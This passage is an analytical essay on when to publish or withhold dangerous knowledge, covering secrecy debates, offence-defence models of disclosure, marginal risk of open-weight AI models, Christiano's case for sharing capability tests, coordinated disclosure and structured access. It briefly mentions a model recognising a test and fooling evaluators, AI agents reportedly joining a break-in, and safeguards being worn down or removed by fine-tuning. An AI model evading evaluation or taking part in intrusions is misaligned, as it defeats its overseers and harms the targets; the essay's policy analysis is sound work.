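A more general reply to both Mill and Millidge is that correcting errors takes many informed people but not everyone. Suppose a secret risk assessment contains a mistake, and each independent reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, with five reviewers, about 88% with twenty, and over 99% with fifty. Showing the assessment to a million more people could add less than one percentage point, and would give it to many readers who might misuse it.

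Millidge's criticism still matters here because the calculation assumes that the reviewers don't share the same blind spots. If a company picks fifty reviewers who all trained in the same few places and hope to work for it again, the last forty-five may add little to the first five. There need to be enough reviewers, and they need to come from outside the circle that made the judgement.

Full publication can make errors harder to correct. In *The Value of Openness in Open Science*, Santana uses case studies to argue that practices meant to increase transparency and sharing among scientists sometimes backfire, and that scientists should balance openness against their other values.

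### Whether secrecy weakens those who practise it

Another argument for openness appeals to self-interest. According to The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*, the physicist Niels Bohr hoped that openness about nuclear research would remove the fear behind an arms race. He made this case to the United Nations in a 1950 open letter. He also called openness the best weapon of a democracy, a phrase that Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor, took up in his essay *The Weapon of Openness*.

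He uses "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepts that this also helps a country's enemies, but claims that over a long peacetime rivalry, an open society gains more from its own openness than its rivals do. Part of his evidence is that technology developed fastest in the most open places, western Europe and America during the industrial revolution. This correlation could have many other causes.

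Kantrowitz's account of how secrecy does damage is more persuasive. Technical progress requires people to propose unexpected ideas and correct mistakes. An outsider with a new idea usually has to win support elsewhere before a hierarchy will listen, which is very difficult if the project is secret. Kantrowitz separates ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Scientists attack cherished errors in journals and open meetings, but inside a secret project the dispute tends to become a political fight that the more powerful side wins.

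Secrecy also encourages corruption. President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information forbade officials to classify anything to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. Kantrowitz treats this list as a short guide to how people actually use secrecy. Staff who see colleagues abuse secrecy and go unpunished copy them. The habit spreads slowly, so a new organisation set up in an emergency can keep secrets and still work well for a while. He thinks this is why secrecy served the United States well in the Second World War.

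Kantrowitz gives an example from cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, objected to open research by a handful of university mathematicians, partly because it worried that foreign governments would learn from the research that their own codes were insecure. He points out that the NSA evidently expected other countries' experts, working in secret, to miss weaknesses that a few mathematicians would find in the open, and if so, American experts working in secret could miss things too.

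Even Kantrowitz would keep some things secret, such as the positions of submarines. In the dispute over Reagan's planned missile defence, which an enemy might have fooled with decoy warheads, he would have kept the decoy designs secret but funded open research into whether a defence could tell decoys from warheads. The public needed that research, but not the designs, to judge whether the system would work.

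In *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, Will Bradshaw finds Kantrowitz's essay convincing but distrusts it, partly because it supports his own leanings and partly because it offers few examples and fewer sources. He also notes a large counterexample, which is that private companies develop most of their products in secret and don't seem to decay as Kantrowitz says secret government projects do.

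Market pressure would do little to correct a developer's mistakes about a dangerous capability. A firm that hides its designs still finds out when people stop buying its product, so the market corrects some of its mistakes. But while customers will notice if an AI model writes bad code, they have no way to notice that its developer has badly underestimated how much it could help a poisoner.

Bradshaw adds his own worry that the gains from secrecy come quickly and are easy to see, while the damage builds up slowly and the secrecy itself hides it. An organisation could therefore stay secretive long after secrecy had stopped benefiting it, and its early successes would protect its reputation.

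A commenter named Greg objected that listing the ways secrecy can go wrong doesn't show how much of it to have, just as the dangers of detaining psychiatric patients don't show that no one should ever be detained. He also gave two examples of secrecy succeeding. The NSA had probably discovered an important codebreaking technique years before academics published it, and the early secrecy of Szilard and his colleagues may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead. The NSA example is stronger, because the later work on German graphite weakens the other one. Bradshaw replied that only major successes by institutions with a long history of secret research would count as evidence against Kantrowitz.

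By the end they agreed that they differed on whether the damage from secrecy grows with time. Suppose that secrecy is worth £10 million a year to a project. If the damage is £2 million every year, secrecy remains worthwhile indefinitely. If the damage starts at £2 million and rises by £2 million each year, it matches the benefit in the fifth year, and by the end of the ninth the total damage has cancelled out the total benefit. Greg saw no sign that the NSA or the big defence contractors were dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s, though he admitted that larger budgets could have hidden a decline. Neither had data that could settle the question.

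Kantrowitz's argument is therefore a weak case against withholding a test result for a few weeks, and a stronger one against withholding it permanently. His idea of cherished errors applies even to short delays, because a company that has announced a launch date has a strong interest in believing that its model is safe.

### What people can demand to know

The arguments so far would fail if secrecy turned out to produce better decisions. Some people also object to secrecy because they think those who make decisions affecting others owe them an explanation, however good the decisions are.

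In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed a test for actions that affect other people's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he held that such actions are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", meaning that the rule the person is acting on could not survive being made public.

The test can show only that an action is wrong, so a rule that passes may still be unjust. A dictator with enough soldiers, for example, can announce that he will execute rebels without undermining his plan. The test also applies to the rule behind an action, which leaves room for particular secrets. The police can openly defend a policy of surprise raids even though they can't announce the date of a raid on the local mafia. Some US agencies go further and refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. The encyclopedia suggests that even this could pass, as long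 as people can debate the permitted grounds for refusal and there are checks on how officials use them.

The test works fairly well for AI developers. Most people would probably approve if a company published a rule that it withholds instructions that would help an amateur make a pathogen. But the company could hardly publish a rule that it withholds test results that might put off buyers, because customers would immediately wonder what it was hiding.

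Sissela Bok's *Secrets*, an early-1980s study of the ethics of concealment, takes a more practical approach than Kant. Bok doesn't treat secrecy as wrong in itself, since everyone needs some control over what others know about them, but she presumes against it when the people keeping the secret have power over others. On this view, anyone who has to live with a policy or a risk can demand the reasons for it.

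The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite position. He judged actions by their effect on general happiness, and he thought it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. Lying was one of his examples. A few well-judged lies might do good, but if everyone knew that lying was sometimes acceptable, people would lie too often and for bad reasons. His uncomfortable conclusion was that the idea that secrecy can make an action right should itself stay fairly secret.

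Sidgwick's reasoning is consistent, and for some information it may be correct. But a self-serving official could defend himself with the same reasoning, and the public could not tell him apart from an honest one. Bruce Schneier and David Lie raise a related worry about private companies that make such decisions alone.

People who work on preventing engineered pandemics have complained about secrecy in their own field. One critic wrote that newcomers defer to senior figures whose reasoning they never hear, because discussing specific threats might help an attacker. The newcomers then settle on a few approved projects, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light. Advisers who ask governments for money can't fully explain why they need it, which has made other experts suspicious of them. One broadly sympathetic professor said he couldn't understand how they expected to solve a problem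 whose nature they couldn't discuss.

Stockpiling respirators is an example. The critic estimated that powered respirators for 1% of the world's population (80 million people) would cost $40 billion at $500 each, before storage. Because they last about five years, maintaining the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year. A finance minister would reasonably ask what sort of pandemic could justify that and whether respirators would stop it, and answering fully requires describing the threat. In reply, a grantmaker in the field agreed the problem was real, but said much of his organisation's silence had other causes, such as lack of time, relations with donors and public image. He thought those would be easier to fix.

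None of this gives the public a right to the means of causing harm. People who live beside a chemical plant can fairly demand to know that it stores a toxic gas, how far a leak might spread and why the plant is there, but not the code for the gate. Paul Christiano's argument for sharing capability findings depends on a similar distinction. In some cases the reason can't be given without revealing the secret, and then the most that people can ask is for somebody they trust to see it for them.

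### "Known to everyone"

The boldest defence of openness, which goes well beyond Mill, Kantrowitz or Kant, is MadHatter's (2023) *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a post on the forum LessWrong. MadHatter claims that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works, and argues that because secrets leak, a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everybody knows it. On this view, a secret shared by a few people protects no one and only gives them power over the rest. MadHatter concludes that anyone who knows of an information hazard, and suspects that somebody else knows it too, has a duty to publish it after warning their government.

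MadHatter argues that every dangerous process has a limiting step that governments can control. Everyone may know roughly how to make a nuclear weapon, but other countries notice when one starts buying centrifuge parts.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked whether an expert who finds an easy way to make deadly new pandemic viruses with widely available equipment should post the instructions online. MadHatter said that the expert should do as computer security researchers do, and warn the authorities privately and wait. Byrnes's answer to how long the expert should wait before publishing was "Infinity". He imagined the CDC, the US public health agency, replying that regulators had nothing to restrict because the equipment is everywhere, and that the agency had been working on defences for decades without finishing them.

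MadHatter proposed waiting 90 days, the standard period in computer security, if the agency refused to discuss the matter seriously. If the agency did engage, the expert should wait as long as it asked, unless it seemed to be exploiting the delay. The overall rule became "90 days, plus or minus a few decades", as conscience required. That period is too flexible to be much of a rule, and accepting it already means giving up the idea that wide knowledge makes people safe.

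For a while the two were arguing about different things. MadHatter's deeper fear was that governments and large companies would monopolise powerful language models and use them to shape public opinion. MadHatter also argued that researchers had long ago published the basics of making viruses more dangerous, and that open discussion of Covid in early 2020 had done good. Byrnes replied that he strongly favoured telling the public what such research is and why it matters, but opposed enabling millions of people to do it in their garages.

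He then put the chance that a fairly able amateur with a small budget could make a vaccine-resistant virus today at about zero, and asked whether MadHatter would wave a magic wand that raised it to 90%. MadHatter conceded that the post might be leaving out something important, and offered instead to wave a wand that would give the knowledge to every government, starting with MadHatter's own. But that would still keep the knowledge secret within a limited group, which the post had called a power play.

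Another reader had already pointed out the basic weakness by asking about a huge bomb that anyone could make from household items. MadHatter agreed that this would be a counterexample if it were possible, and hoped that it wasn't. The claim therefore depends on nature being lucky enough for us that every catastrophic technology has a step governments can control. Bostrom describes the same luck in his example of easy nuclear weapons. At the earlier rate of one willing user per million adults, there would be about 5,000 people to stop if everyone had the knowledge. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which everyone knows that a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, but the bombs go off anyway.

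Martin Randall, who later reviewed the post, argued for a more modest version. He divided hazards into those that reliably cause catastrophe and those that people can mitigate. If the first kind existed, he argued, humanity would already be doomed, because secrets get out. He concluded that a person who finds a hazard can't tell alone which kind it is, so they do best to follow a process of responsible disclosure. His conclusion is sensible, but the premise about doom is too strong. A secret that will leak in thirty years may still be worth keeping if thirty years is long enough to develop a vaccine. MadHatter's original post had noted in passing that a secret could be stable for a long time without being stable forever, and most of the case for withholding rests on that point.

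Wide knowledge helps when ordinary people can do something with it. IEET's *Open the Future* argues that defences improve as more people take part. Its example is Folding@Home, in which tens of thousands of volunteers lent their computers to research on how proteins fold, without needing to know how to make a pathogen.

The arguments that hold up support broad knowledge of the dangers and of the reasons for secrecy, but they still allow dangerous instructions to be kept from almost everyone. Kantrowitz's argument is less secure than the others because it assumes that secret organisations decay over the long term, which nobody has measured. The arguments from the need for outside criticism and the duty to give reasons hold even without that assumption. A developer that accepted the last two arguments would admit that it was withholding something, explain why, and let independent people it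 had not chosen check the explanation. This is hardest when the idea itself is dangerous, since even a careful explanation might tell a capable attacker what to look for.

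## Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

Computer-security experts often say there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". The two contradict each other as general rules, but Swire (2004) argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that each is right in some circumstances. Anyone deciding whether to publish has to estimate how much the information would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

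The two estimates give four combinations. Information that helps defenders a lot and attackers very little should be public. Supporters of open-source software (software whose code anyone can read) assume their code fits this description. Information that does the reverse should stay secret, like the position of a warship. If information helps neither side much, usually because it is already easy to find, secrecy achieves little. The decision is hard when information would help both sides a lot, such as a warning that describes a new type of attack.

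The right choice also depends on how the defenders are organised. An army knows who its soldiers are and can order them to fix a weakness, so it doesn't need to tell the public. The maker of a popular program may have millions of users it can't contact privately or order to do anything. Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders more in that situation.

### Hidden pits and repeated attacks

Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft of the argument, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in. But anyone who survives or sees it happen can tell others where the pit is, so it works much less well against later trespassers unless the owner keeps moving it. Attackers can try to break a mass-market program again and again with almost no effort and tell each other what worked, so hiding the program's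 design is a weak defence. A password works better because each user has a different one, so learning Alice's doesn't help a thief get into Bob's account.

The safeguards on a public chatbot are in much the same position as the program, since anyone can try thousands of requests until one gets through. A recipe for a weapon is different because attackers have to discover it or get it from somebody, whereas they can wear down a defence by testing it.

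Swire also describes a case where disclosing a weakness does not lead to a fix. At some points in history, the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers wrote. Announcing a weakness at such a time would have told more people how to read the messages without helping anyone write safer ones.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, to argue for openness. In its model, hackers choose which system to examine for flaws. Good hackers report what they find, while bad ones exploit or sell it. Bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw, and closed systems take more effort to examine than open ones. Suppose a flaw is worth £2,000 to a researcher and £50,000 to a criminal, and examining a closed system costs £5,000. The researcher would lose money by examining it, but the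 criminal might profit.

They prove that if enough hackers take part, good hackers are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in an open system than in a closed one. This holds in every equilibrium, where no hacker would gain by choosing differently. The number doesn't have to be huge, because if an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1%.

The proof requires that at least a few of the good hackers can examine an open system at no cost. It also measures security by who finds the flaw first, assuming that a good hacker's report leads to a repair. That assumption is reasonable for a flaw in a web browser, but it would be a poor one for a method of making a pathogen, because a well-meaning biologist who finds the method first may have nothing to repair.

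### Races between governments and terrorists

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied when a government should publish information that might help terrorists. Their answer depends on the type of information and which side can use it better.

Some information is general, such as data about how a telephone network or a food supply works. Terrorists and defenders can both search this data for weaknesses that neither knew about, and publishing it speeds up both searches. Shapiro and Siegel expect the defenders to win most of these races because they have universities and research institutes on their side, while a terrorist cell has very few analysts. Searching for longer doesn't necessarily help the terrorists, since it gives the defenders time to repair more targets.

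In one example, academics used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade a US border check. They also showed that taking more fingerprints from some travellers would improve the system, even if the terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The government moved to adopt a version of this change. The officials in charge had never considered the weakness, so they wouldn't have known which experts to consult privately. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to share information only with selected people.

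Selective sharing is easier when a government already knows that a particular target is weak, because it can tell the owner. But the owner may not act. The company that runs a chemical plant would pay to rebuild it after an attack, but probably wouldn't pay all the medical and cleanup costs of the people nearby, so it will tend to spend too little on protection. After the attacks of September 2001, the US nuclear regulator didn't require power plants to be able to resist some weapons, because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against. Shapiro and Siegel argue that public knowledge of a weakness can put pressure on such companies.

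For a known weakness, their advice is clear only at the extremes. A government should keep quiet if terrorists probably don't know about the weakness and publication would do little to improve the defence. It should publish if they probably do know and publication would improve the defence a lot. In other cases, somebody has to estimate how likely terrorists are to know and how much publication would help, and that person may not be neutral.

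Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 US homeland security officials and found that 67% thought secrecy had increased since 2000. But 60% said that the changes in how the government controlled information had made no difference to safety from terrorism or had reduced it. 53% thought a political backlash would be very likely if terrorists attacked a weakness that had been published. The officials were all alumni of a single training centre, and only 38% of those invited replied, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, officials have a clear incentive to keep information secret, because they can expect blame for an attack that follows publication, whereas few people will connect an attack with information they withheld.

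### Shevlane and Dafoe's list

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) turns this kind of reasoning into a list of things to estimate before publishing research. The overall result, which the paper calls the offence-defence balance of knowledge, is whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more once it is public.

The first factor is counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it themselves or hearing about it from other attackers. If they almost certainly would, publication gives them little. People have measured how often separate hackers find the same software flaw, but for most other knowledge this chance is a guess. The estimate should also cover less capable attackers, because a hostile government may have scientists who could repeat a piece of research, while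 most criminals do not.

Attackers also have to be able to use what is published. They may never see a paper or may not understand it, and even those who understand it may lack the necessary skills and equipment, which can take years to acquire. But attackers can sometimes use knowledge intended for defence, for instance by studying a detector's design to evade it.

Together, these two factors mean that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Let *a* be the chance that a group could apply a published method, and *d* the chance that it would have discovered the method anyway. The probability that publication gives the group a new ability is then roughly *a* × (1 − *d*). With invented figures, this probability is 0.05 for both an amateur with *a* = 0.05 and *d* = 0 and a state laboratory with *a* = 1 and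 *d* = 0.95. It is 0.63 for a trained but unoriginal team with *a* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1.

A chemist in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, may have been in this zone. According to a study that Shapiro and Siegel cite, he reportedly worked out how to make a nerve agent only after finding a formula in a chemistry magazine.

Which attackers a publication helps depends on the type of knowledge it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an idea, publishing it may help even very capable attackers. If the publication includes a program that carries out the attack, it helps people with hardly any skill. One AI paper can help several groups at once. Its central idea helps experts who couldn't quite have come up with it themselves, its code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and the model weights help anyone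 who couldn't afford to train the model.

Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same two tests to defenders. A warning does little good if the defenders already know about the danger or can't understand the paper. They add three more questions about what would happen after publication:

- How many more people would work on a solution?
- Does an effective solution exist, or is the weakness part of how the system works?
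- How hard would it be to spread the solution to everyone who needs it?

A website can fix a flaw for all its users at once by changing its own code, but if the fix is a new lock, millions of people have to buy one.

Their examples show how much the answers vary. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and distribute the repair online. Scientists still had no vaccine against HIV after decades of work, so a paper that helps people make a similarly difficult virus might bring no protection at all. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and said that only replacing the systems would fully fix it. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the customs of his own field, where repairs are easy. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium is an extreme case, because it does not help anyone protect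 themselves against a nuclear weapon.

### A worked example

The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose that *n* capable attackers hold some piece of knowledge, that each would do harm *h* in a year if every target were unprotected, and that defenders have protected a share *p* of the targets. The expected harm per year is

*n* × *h* × (1 − *p*)

| Decision | *n* | *p* | Expected harm |
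|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the flaw | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8*h* |
| Publish a flaw that people can repair | 10 | 0.9 | 1.0*h* |
| Publish a flaw that people can't easily repair | 10 | 0.2 | 8.0*h* |
| Withhold, but nine attackers find it anyway | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1*h* |

In both middle rows, publishing gives five times as many attackers the knowledge. It still reduces the harm when the flaw is repairable, because most targets are soon safe, but it more than quadruples the harm when the flaw is hard to repair. In the last row, withholding gains nothing, even if the flaw is hard to repair, because the attackers already have the knowledge and few defenders do.

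Publishing adds eight attackers in this example. It beats withholding only if 10 × (1 − *p*) is below 1.8, which means defenders have to protect more than 82% of the targets.

They also have to do it quickly. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Suppose *p* stays at 0.1 after publication until a repair is ready, then jumps to 0.9. The harm is 9*h* a year before the repair and 1*h* a year afterwards. If the repair takes more than a tenth of the year, or about five weeks, publishing does more harm over that year than withholding.

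Privately telling the people who can repair the flaw, then publishing once the repair is ready, does better than either. The harm is then 1.8*h* a year until the repair and 1*h* a year afterwards, if nobody leaks the flaw. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* describes warning them privately first as best practice in computer security, so the field favours immediate publication less than its slogan suggests.

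Among other simplifications, the formula treats all attackers as equally dangerous and assumes that an attacker who finds a target protected will give up. Shapiro and Siegel point out that terrorists may instead attack their second choice, which the government could value more.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think that neither this argument nor the claim that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print should count. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

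In the worked example, publishing the flaw that people can't easily repair raises the expected harm from 1.8*h* to 8*h*, an increase of 6.2*h*. Suppose ten laboratories know of the flaw, and each is 90% sure that one of the others will publish it. Each calculates that its own paper would add only a tenth of the increase, or 0.62*h*. If being first seems worth more than that, all ten will publish, and the expected harm will rise by the full 6.2*h*. Their predictions about each other come true because they all reason the same way, and a rule that they all followed would prevent this.

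A rule against publishing has no effect on people who ignore it. In 1939 Joliot's group in Paris doubted that every physicist would keep a pact of secrecy, and then ended it by publishing. If a rival will publish next month regardless, a laboratory that stays silent prevents at most a month of harm and may also deprive defenders of a month's warning.

Many people who study the release of AI models therefore prefer to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies this to open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the method. The analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, gives evidence of the added risk,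 considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet can show that an alarming ability changes very little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes early studies of 2023 chatbots in which people with only the internet obtained information related to biological weapons about as often as people who also had AI. Those chatbots were much weaker than later models, so the result illustrates the method well but is poor evidence about current risks.

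Marginal risk is often hard to measure. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to measure it for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a release adds minimal risk if the same ability is easy to get elsewhere, but that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. A comparison on the day of release also can't establish how much harm will follow, because users can train an open-weight model further and weaken its safeguards.

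Comparing each release only with the one before also misses how small increases add up. If each of ten releases increases the number of capable attackers by 10%, each one looks minor, but together they multiply the number by about 2.6. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators need to set a tolerable level of risk beforehand. Better defences could also keep the added risk low as models improve.

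Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is a reasonable guard against this kind of accumulation, but it goes too far by excluding what is already in print. No decision by the field today can remove a method from textbooks that have contained it for years. Predictions about what others *will* publish deserve more suspicion, because they give ambitious researchers a convenient excuse and because one's own choices may influence other people's. A doctoral student has little such influence and can fairly take into account a rival's paper that is certain to appear. A leading AI company or a major conference should give the rule much more weight, since others are likely to copy what it does.

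### Why AI research may help attackers more

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, and AI researchers argued about whether to publish models that could write fake news. Several who favoured publication borrowed their reasons from computer security. They said that attackers could easily build their own models, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy was not an effective defence.

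Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these reasons depend on repairs being easy, and that misuse of AI often exploits the way people deal with each other. They gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful, very old and impossible to change with a software update. Warning the public that any text or recording might be fake may also make people stop believing the real ones.

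Automatic detection of AI-made material might help defenders, but it has problems. To study machine-written fake news, researchers built Grover, a model that writes it. When they removed the articles their detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could therefore use it to select the articles most likely to get through. Detecting a cloned voice on the telephone might require monitoring everybody's calls, and would sometimes flag a real person as a fake.

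Defenders may also learn little from publication that they wouldn't have found out themselves. In many cases the defender would be a large company such as Facebook, which employs its own AI researchers and is more likely than most attackers to make the discovery independently.

From this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They rely on reasoning and a few examples rather than a count of cases, so their conclusion is best taken as a reason not to assume that what works for software works for AI. They also advise judging a whole line of research, because later work may remove the weakness that makes a single paper look harmless. For example, one objection to the fears about GPT-2 was that its text was hard to steer, but other researchers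 had already begun to solve that problem.

Their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse. They leave out wider effects such as unemployment or military instability, as well as accidents, though they suggest that a similar analysis would work with careless users in place of attackers. They also don't count the benefits of publication outside security, such as economic growth, scientific progress and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing. A paper could therefore be bad for security by their analysis and still be worth publishing.

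Their main reason also applies less well to an AI model that finds flaws in software. People can patch the programs it attacks, but somebody has to write and install a patch for every flaw, and the model may find flaws faster than people can do that.

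## Telling people about a danger without supplying the means

A developer can announce that its model finds serious flaws in web browsers, but withhold the details of those flaws, the testers' methods and the model itself. People who favour this approach think the announcement gives defenders much of what they need without giving attackers the means to attack.

### Christiano's argument for sharing test results

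In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that telling people what AI models can and can't do makes powerful AI considerably less dangerous, even if it also attracts investment. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. He wanted testers to share their tasks, their results and frank descriptions of each system's strengths and weaknesses.

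His main reason is that underestimating a model leads people to take too few precautions. A company decides how well to guard a model's weights by asking how much harm a thief could do with them, so it will guard them badly if it doesn't know what the model can do. It might also assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and trust a test that the model has recognized as one. Governments respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

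One objection to publishing this information is that it also speeds up AI development. Investors who learn that models are better than they thought will spend more, and researchers can use good tests to find out what to improve. Christiano accepts both effects but thinks they are fairly small. The people working hardest to advance AI already know the models well, so published results mostly inform outsiders, such as officials. Progress also depends on chips, money and trained staff. Some ideas are also very hard to hold back. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently thought of having a model write out its reasoning step by step.

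Christiano also thinks some of the lost time is regained later. If extra investment in AI agents brings progress forward by one day, he guesses that later progress would slow by about half a day, because people would already have made the easiest improvements. He also guesses that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, since researchers will have real failures to study, so the half day regained would make up for the day lost. But he would accept any estimate from 0 to 0.9 days for the time regained, so the net result could be anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

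His overall estimate, which he called a "wild guess", was that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the downsides. Nobody has measured either, so the ratio is best read as an expression of his confidence.

Part of Christiano's case is less convincing now. He considered agents an unusually safe kind of AI because they work through steps that people can read and judge, so he worried less about speeding up progress on them. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, according to a METR investigation described in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He could reply that he meant agents assembled from parts that people understand, and his five-to-ten estimate doesn't depend on agents being safe. Still, anyone who uses his argument today should probably count faster progress on agents as a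 real drawback.

The argument is also narrower than it looks, because Christiano was mostly concerned with AI systems escaping human control. He weighed the benefits against the harm of faster progress, not against the risk of a poisoner learning something useful from a test report. He would also publish small improvements in agent design where testers can't easily separate them from the results. For example, if a tester got a high score by giving the model better tools, readers of a report explaining the score would also learn which tools to build.

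On the unilateralist's curse, Christiano said he believed most AI safety researchers agreed with him, and that he would become more doubtful if a majority in some relevant community opposed sharing. He denied that silence was the safe default, arguing that keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do could easily lead to catastrophe.

### Public strategy, restricted technique

Some people who study catastrophic risks apply a similar rule to every technology. They would publicly discuss the dangers and the strategy for dealing with them, but not publish technical details. Defenders need a full list of dangers to decide which to work on first, whereas an attacker needs working knowledge of only one. A public list without instructions therefore helps defenders more.

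For dangers that could end humanity, the value of a public statement is then

*V* = *S* − *R*

where *S* is how much the statement improves humanity's chance of survival through better preparation, and *R* is how much it raises the chance of catastrophe by informing people who want one. The rule assumes that *S* is usually larger for strategy and *R* for technique.

The weakness of this approach is that a warning can itself supply some of the means. Sometimes the hard part of an attack is realising that a technology could be misused in a particular way, and the remaining steps are routine for a trained person. Publishing the general idea then gives an attacker most of what they need. Even a remark that nobody is discussing the dangers of some field could lead a malicious reader to look there, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Publishing an idea that experts find obvious can still be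 dangerous, because most criminals are not experts and can pick up an idea they would never have had themselves.

Full publicity may also add little to *S*. In biology, the people who can reduce a particular risk are often a small, known group of academics and officials, so someone can tell them directly. A charity deciding how to divide its money needs to know that engineered pandemics are a serious threat, but not which pathogen worries the experts most.

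That reply works only if the people who need to know are easy to identify. The officials in charge of America's border fingerprint checks, for instance, would not have known whom to consult. And someone who wants to build small local water and power supplies as backups for the large networks can hardly win public support without saying what might make those networks fail.

Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing different questions. A biologist could ask which outbreak would be hardest for health authorities to detect, but the answer would help an attacker. The biologist could instead ask how disease surveillance is likely to improve, and which improvements would help against almost any outbreak. That answer is much safer to publish and may be nearly as useful to a health ministry, though the biologist may miss a gap that the first question would have revealed.

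### Reporting an ability before announcing it

Where defenders need more than a general warning, they can get the details before the public hears anything. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adapts this idea from computer security, where researchers tell a program's maker about a flaw before they publish it. In the proposed American system, a report would go through four stages:

1. A finder discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder might work for the developer or a government, or might be an independent researcher. The law would require some finders to report, and others could volunteer.
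2. A coordinator inside the US government receives the report and judges how serious it is, preferably using a common scale like those that computer-security teams use.
3. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to defenders. These are mainly government agencies, organised into working groups with a lead agency for each kind of danger.
4. The defenders investigate and respond, with as much time as possible before the ability becomes public.

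Governments could use the time to protect vulnerable systems, AI companies could strengthen their safeguards, and firms that rent out computing power could improve their security and keep records. In one of the proposal's two imagined cases, a company finds before release that its model is good at attacking computers, and works with the government to use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, somebody improves a freely available biological design tool enough to give real help with designing pathogens, and the government can only follow developments and gradually prepare countermeasures.

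The two cases show how much AI abilities differ from software flaws. One software maker can usually repair a flaw, and everyone knows what a repair would look like. A model that can break into thousands of different programs creates work for all their makers. With the biological tool, it is unclear when the private period should end, because nobody can say when the countermeasures will be good enough.

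The proposal also depends on finders knowing what to report. Many of the experts interviewed for it thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Companies worried about liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little if they feared that some reports weren't legally protected. The mandatory reporting that the proposal hoped to strengthen rested on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

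### Using a model without holding it

People can't use a recipe without reading it, but they can use an AI model without seeing its weights. A developer can therefore restrict access to the weights and still give the public many of the model's benefits. Toby Shevlane, who co-wrote the list of questions about attackers and defenders, proposed this in 2022 under the name "structured access". It aims to let people use a system for safe purposes while preventing them from copying it, altering it or using it for dangerous ones.

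In practice, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, where software can check each request before the model answers and each answer before the user sees it. The developer can also keep records, limit how many requests a user sends, and give different people different permissions. Biologists have proposed varying permissions in this way for protein-design data, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so for the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra.

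None of these controls works once the weights are released. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the system card for two open-weight models, warns of this.

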